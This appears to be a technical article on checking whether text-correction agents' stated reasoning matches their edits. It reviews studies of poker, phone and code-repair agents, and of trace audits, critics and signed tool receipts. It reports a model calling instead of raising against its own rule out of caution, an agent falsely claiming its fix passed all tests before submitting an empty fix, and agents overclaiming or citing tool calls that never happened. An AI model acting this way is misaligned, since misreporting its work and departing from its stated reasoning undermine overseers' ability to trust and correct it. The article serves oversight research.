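*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured the two links in games of Texas Hold'em between language models. Poker suits this because a program can calculate a reasonable action for every hand. To expose the model's reasoning, Wang had it write four labelled lines before acting: its equity (estimated chance of winning), the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that payment, so paying 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or about 0.167. The prompt told the model to raise when its equity was more than 0.05 above the pot odds, fold when it was below them, and call in between.

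The lower three rows of the table divide up the decisions that differed from the program's and had all four lines readable.

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action contradicted the labelled decision | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Action contradicted the decision found in free text | 26.4 | not usable |
| Errors from a poor estimate of equity | 37.8 | 51.5 |
| Errors from misapplying the stated rule | 33.4 | 8.4 |
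| Borderline cases | 28.8 | 40.1 |

The models almost always did what they said they would. The 26.4% mismatch rate came from a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one. A sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" names two actions, so the program often picked the wrong one, and it found no decision at all in about half of Haiku's responses. A corrector should therefore state each decision in a separate field. Missing fields should be counted separately, since DeepSeek left out the label in 38% of its responses and the 1.4% mismatch rate excludes those responses.

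The link from reasoning to decision was weaker. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167 and restated the rule, which required a raise. It then called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of Haiku's 218 such errors, 99.5% were too cautious. The rule may explain part of that, because whenever it requires a raise, any other action is more cautious. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

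Wang treats these decisions as invalid inferences. Some may still have been good poker, since the rule doesn't account for things like a player's position at the table. Either way, the rule Haiku wrote down didn't determine its decision.

Grammar rules have exceptions too. A corrector that mechanically gave every plural subject a plural verb would change "Five miles is a long walk", which is correct. The instruction is safer for rules without exceptions, such as a publisher's date format. A builder also should not expect the same bias towards caution, which in a corrector would mean leaving errors alone, because correctors usually edit too much.

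### Phone and software agents

Agents don't always take the action their thoughts imply. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, studied agents that operate phone apps. They distinguish an *execution gap*, where the thought implies the right action but the agent does something else, from a *reasoning gap*, where the action is right but the thought implies a different one. Execution gaps were more common, and they persisted in the largest models tested.

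One likely reason for the contrast with poker is that a poker action is a single word, while a phone agent has to find the right button on a screen. The method may also inflate the execution gap, because a separate model inferred the action each thought implied, and it could see the screen, so it might have supplied the right action for a vague thought. Anyone judging what edit a thought implies could make the same mistake, because the faulty sentence often makes the correction obvious.

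*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) sorted 108 mismatches between thought and action. In 66 the agent chose the wrong type of action, and in 40 it chose the right type but the wrong target. A corrector could likewise delete a word it had meant to replace, or change the wrong occurrence of "has". The tool that checks anchors would reject a quotation that occurs twice but accept a unique quotation of the wrong words.

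Software agents are closer to text correction because they edit files. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) examined 120 traces, totalling 2,822 steps, from three agents that repair code. They labelled an action as misaligned if it didn't carry out the thought before it, and a thought as contradictory if it conflicted with the previous thought.

| Agent | Misaligned actions, successful runs (%) | Misaligned actions, failed runs (%) | Contradictory thoughts, successful runs (%) | Contradictory thoughts, failed runs (%) |
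|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| OpenHands | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Misaligned actions were rare but more common in failed runs. In one run, RepairAgent wrote that its fix had passed every test and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix. At the next step it wrote that its earlier fixes hadn't worked. The run continued to step 38, although the correct fix was available at step 6.

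Bouzenia and Pradel conclude that a single misalignment can cause a failure, though they acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Twelve of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained a misaligned action, compared with one of its 10 successful runs. But the failed runs were longer, averaging 40 steps compared with 22, so they had more chances to contain a misaligned action. Contradictory thoughts were equally common in failed and successful runs, and RepairAgent misread results slightly more often in the successful ones (4.0% of the time, compared with 3.3%).

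A mismatch may do more lasting damage in prose than in code. An empty code fix usually fails a test, so the agent can notice it. If a text corrector deletes a word instead of replacing it as stated, no test fails and the mistake stays in the document.

### Auditing the reasoning before acting

Some systems check for such faults while the agent is still running. In *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes four lines of reasoning in different styles and selects two to audit. The audit checks for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. The model then rewrites only the faulty steps, and the audit runs again, for up to 10 rounds. In one example, the audit flagged the model's guess that an arena had about 3,700 seats, and the model replaced it with a figure from a source.

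On HotpotQA, a set of multi-passage questions used in the original ReAct tests, the audit found no faults in 81% of the new method's final reasoning with Llama 3.1 8B. That compares with 25% for ordinary chain of thought and 37% for a debate between several agents. The comparison is biased towards the new method because the same audit guided the repairs and scored the results, so any faults it can't detect weren't counted.

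Repairing the reasoning barely changed the accuracy of the answers. Without the repair step, only 34% of the reasoning passed the audit, but 44.0% of the answers were exactly right, compared with 43.7% for the full method. Perhaps the repaired faults didn't affect the answers, or perhaps the model had settled on its answers regardless of the reasoning. A corrector that repairs its thoughts should keep the originals, because the repaired versions may justify an edit better but be less reliable evidence of how the corrector first reached it.

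*DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic to ReAct, a second model that reads each stated intention with its command and can block the command before it runs. On coding tasks, adding only this critic raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-480B by 6.6 points and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.2. The critic rejected about 2% of Opus's actions. For a corrector built on a strong model, checking edits after the run may be enough.

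### Why agreement doesn't prove faithfulness

A trace can't be trusted unless its thoughts and edits agree, but agreement doesn't prove process faithfulness. If the correction in a thought is "have" and the edit inserts "had", the thought can't be an accurate account of the edit. If both use "have", the thought may be accurate, or the model may have produced a suitable reason for an edit it would have made anyway.

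The corrector that changes "combats" to "combat" because "combat" is the more common word would pass every check of this kind. Its thought states a correct rule and "drugs" is plural, so the decision follows, and the edit matches the decision. An edit influenced by an undisclosed cue, such as a label about the writer, would also pass.

An explanation can easily agree with an edit without any causal connection to it. In *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models*, teachers accepted most of GPT-4's explanations of German corrections, even though GPT-4 hadn't made the corrections.

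Finding a mismatch doesn't identify its cause either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* measured whether agents in simple grid worlds had the information they needed and whether they acted on it. Agents sometimes failed despite having the information, but the measurements couldn't identify why each failure happened.

### A checklist for text correction

These checks apply to any ReAct corrector that records its edits. The examples use the text about the Forth Bridge.

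| Problem | Example | What a program can check | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit with no thought behind it | "Firth" becomes "river", and no thought mentions either word | Whether an earlier thought quotes the old or new wording | Whether that thought gives a reason for the edit |
| Thought with no edit | A thought says the verb should be "have", but "has" stays | Whether every task ended in an edit or a decision to keep the text | Whether a thought outside the task list called for a change |
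| Rule that doesn't license the edit | "Has" becomes "had", with subject–verb agreement as the reason | Whether the rule is on an approved list | Whether the rule is correct and justifies this change |
| Evidence that the search didn't return | A thought cites an encyclopedia that appears in no search result | Whether the quoted passage appears in an earlier result | Whether the passage supports the edit |
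| Executed edit that differs from the stated one | The decision says "1890", but the text now says "1980" | Everything, by comparing the two | Nothing |

"Had" does agree with "trains", so the third example may look acceptable at first. But agreement gives no reason to change the tense.

A program can do more of this work if it also describes each edit, as in Kaneko and Okazaki's method. In the German study, the teachers found 121 faulty explanations among 1,986. GPT-4 described the edit wrongly in 65 of them, often by not naming the inserted or deleted word, and gave a wrong reason in only 29.

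*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of agent logs, sets a useful standard for evidence. A cited record must come from outside the agent, predate the claim and contain the exact value, and the log must link the agent's stated basis for the claim to that record. Finding "1890" somewhere in the search results wouldn't be enough.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to make records of tool calls hard to fake. The program that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call with a key the model can't access. In tests with planted errors, the system caught 94% of references to calls that never happened and 91% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It also caught 82% of inferences presented as facts, though detecting these depends partly on the model labelling its own claims accurately. Basu notes that receipts can't show whether the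 agent reasoned correctly from the evidence or whether the tool's output was true.

This checking can be automated. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades the work of personal-assistant agents. Each claim about a run comes with a type of evidence and a location. A program checks exact claims, such as a stored figure. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which sees only the claim and the cited passage, so earlier reasoning can't influence it.

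Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 runs and compared them with clean versions. Their system flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Two other graders that received the full trace caught 74% and 84%, with false alarms on 7% and 13% of clean runs. Both did especially badly when an action had silently failed to change anything, which can be detected only by comparing the trace with the final state.

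For a corrector, the final state is the returned text. The program should apply the logged edits to the source and compare the result with that text, character by character. The Forth Bridge example fails this test. Its trace records two edits and a decision to keep "wants painting", but the returned text has "needs painting", opens with "Train passengers crossing" and has "trains" in place of "them". No thought, decision or log entry supports these three edits. A rewriting step after the loop could cause this mismatch.

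A model that reads the evidence can also go wrong because of how a tool words its results. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared tool responses that left out important qualifications with versions that included them. Agents generally overclaimed much less when the qualifications were included, and the models checking their answers reversed most of their judgements. If a search tool shortens its snippets, as the one in Kai and colleagues' proofreading agent does, the log should record that.

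### A log entry for one edit

This entry covers the correction of the year:

Before making an edit, the model writes down the span it plans to change, the rule it is applying, why the rule applies, the evidence and its decision. In this example, the span is "1980", which the text gives as the date of the first trains on the Forth Bridge. The rule is to correct a date if a reliable source on the same subject gives a different one. The model cites result (a) from its search at step 4, "The Forth Bridge opened to trains in March 1890", and decides to replace "1980" with "1890".

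ADDED BY THE PROGRAM
thought:   step 5, stored unchanged
executed:  (103, 107, "1980", "1890")
checks:    span occurs once in the source         yes
           quotation appears in the cited result  yes
           search came before the edit            yes
           new wording appears in the quotation   yes
           executed edit matches the decision     yes
           edit appears in the returned text      yes

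FOR A READER
           Is the source about the same bridge?
           Does the rule justify this edit?
```

The separate lines for the rule and its application follow Ye and colleagues, who ask for explanations in the form of a syllogism: a general rule, the fact in the text that makes it apply, and the correction. A reader can then reject either the rule or the fact without questioning the other. For a grammatical edit, the evidence field can quote the source sentence. If the edit corrects "has", for example, the field would contain "The trains", which a program can find in the text.

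The model should fill in the decision last. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that cooperate in a game, requires the thoughts to end before the action begins, so that the thoughts can influence the action. Adding the fields may also change how the corrector behaves, a possibility Wang acknowledges for the labelled lines in poker. The builder should therefore measure correction quality again after adding them.

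Decisions to leave text unchanged also need entries. For example, the entry for "wants painting" would include the rule that "wants" can mean "needs" in British English and the decision "keep".

The program can check every edit, but a person will usually read only a sample. If 1% of edits contain a mismatch, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It is better for the reader to focus on edits that failed an automatic check, change facts or figures, or cite a rule that the corrector cites unusually often, and to add a small random sample to catch mismatches outside those groups.
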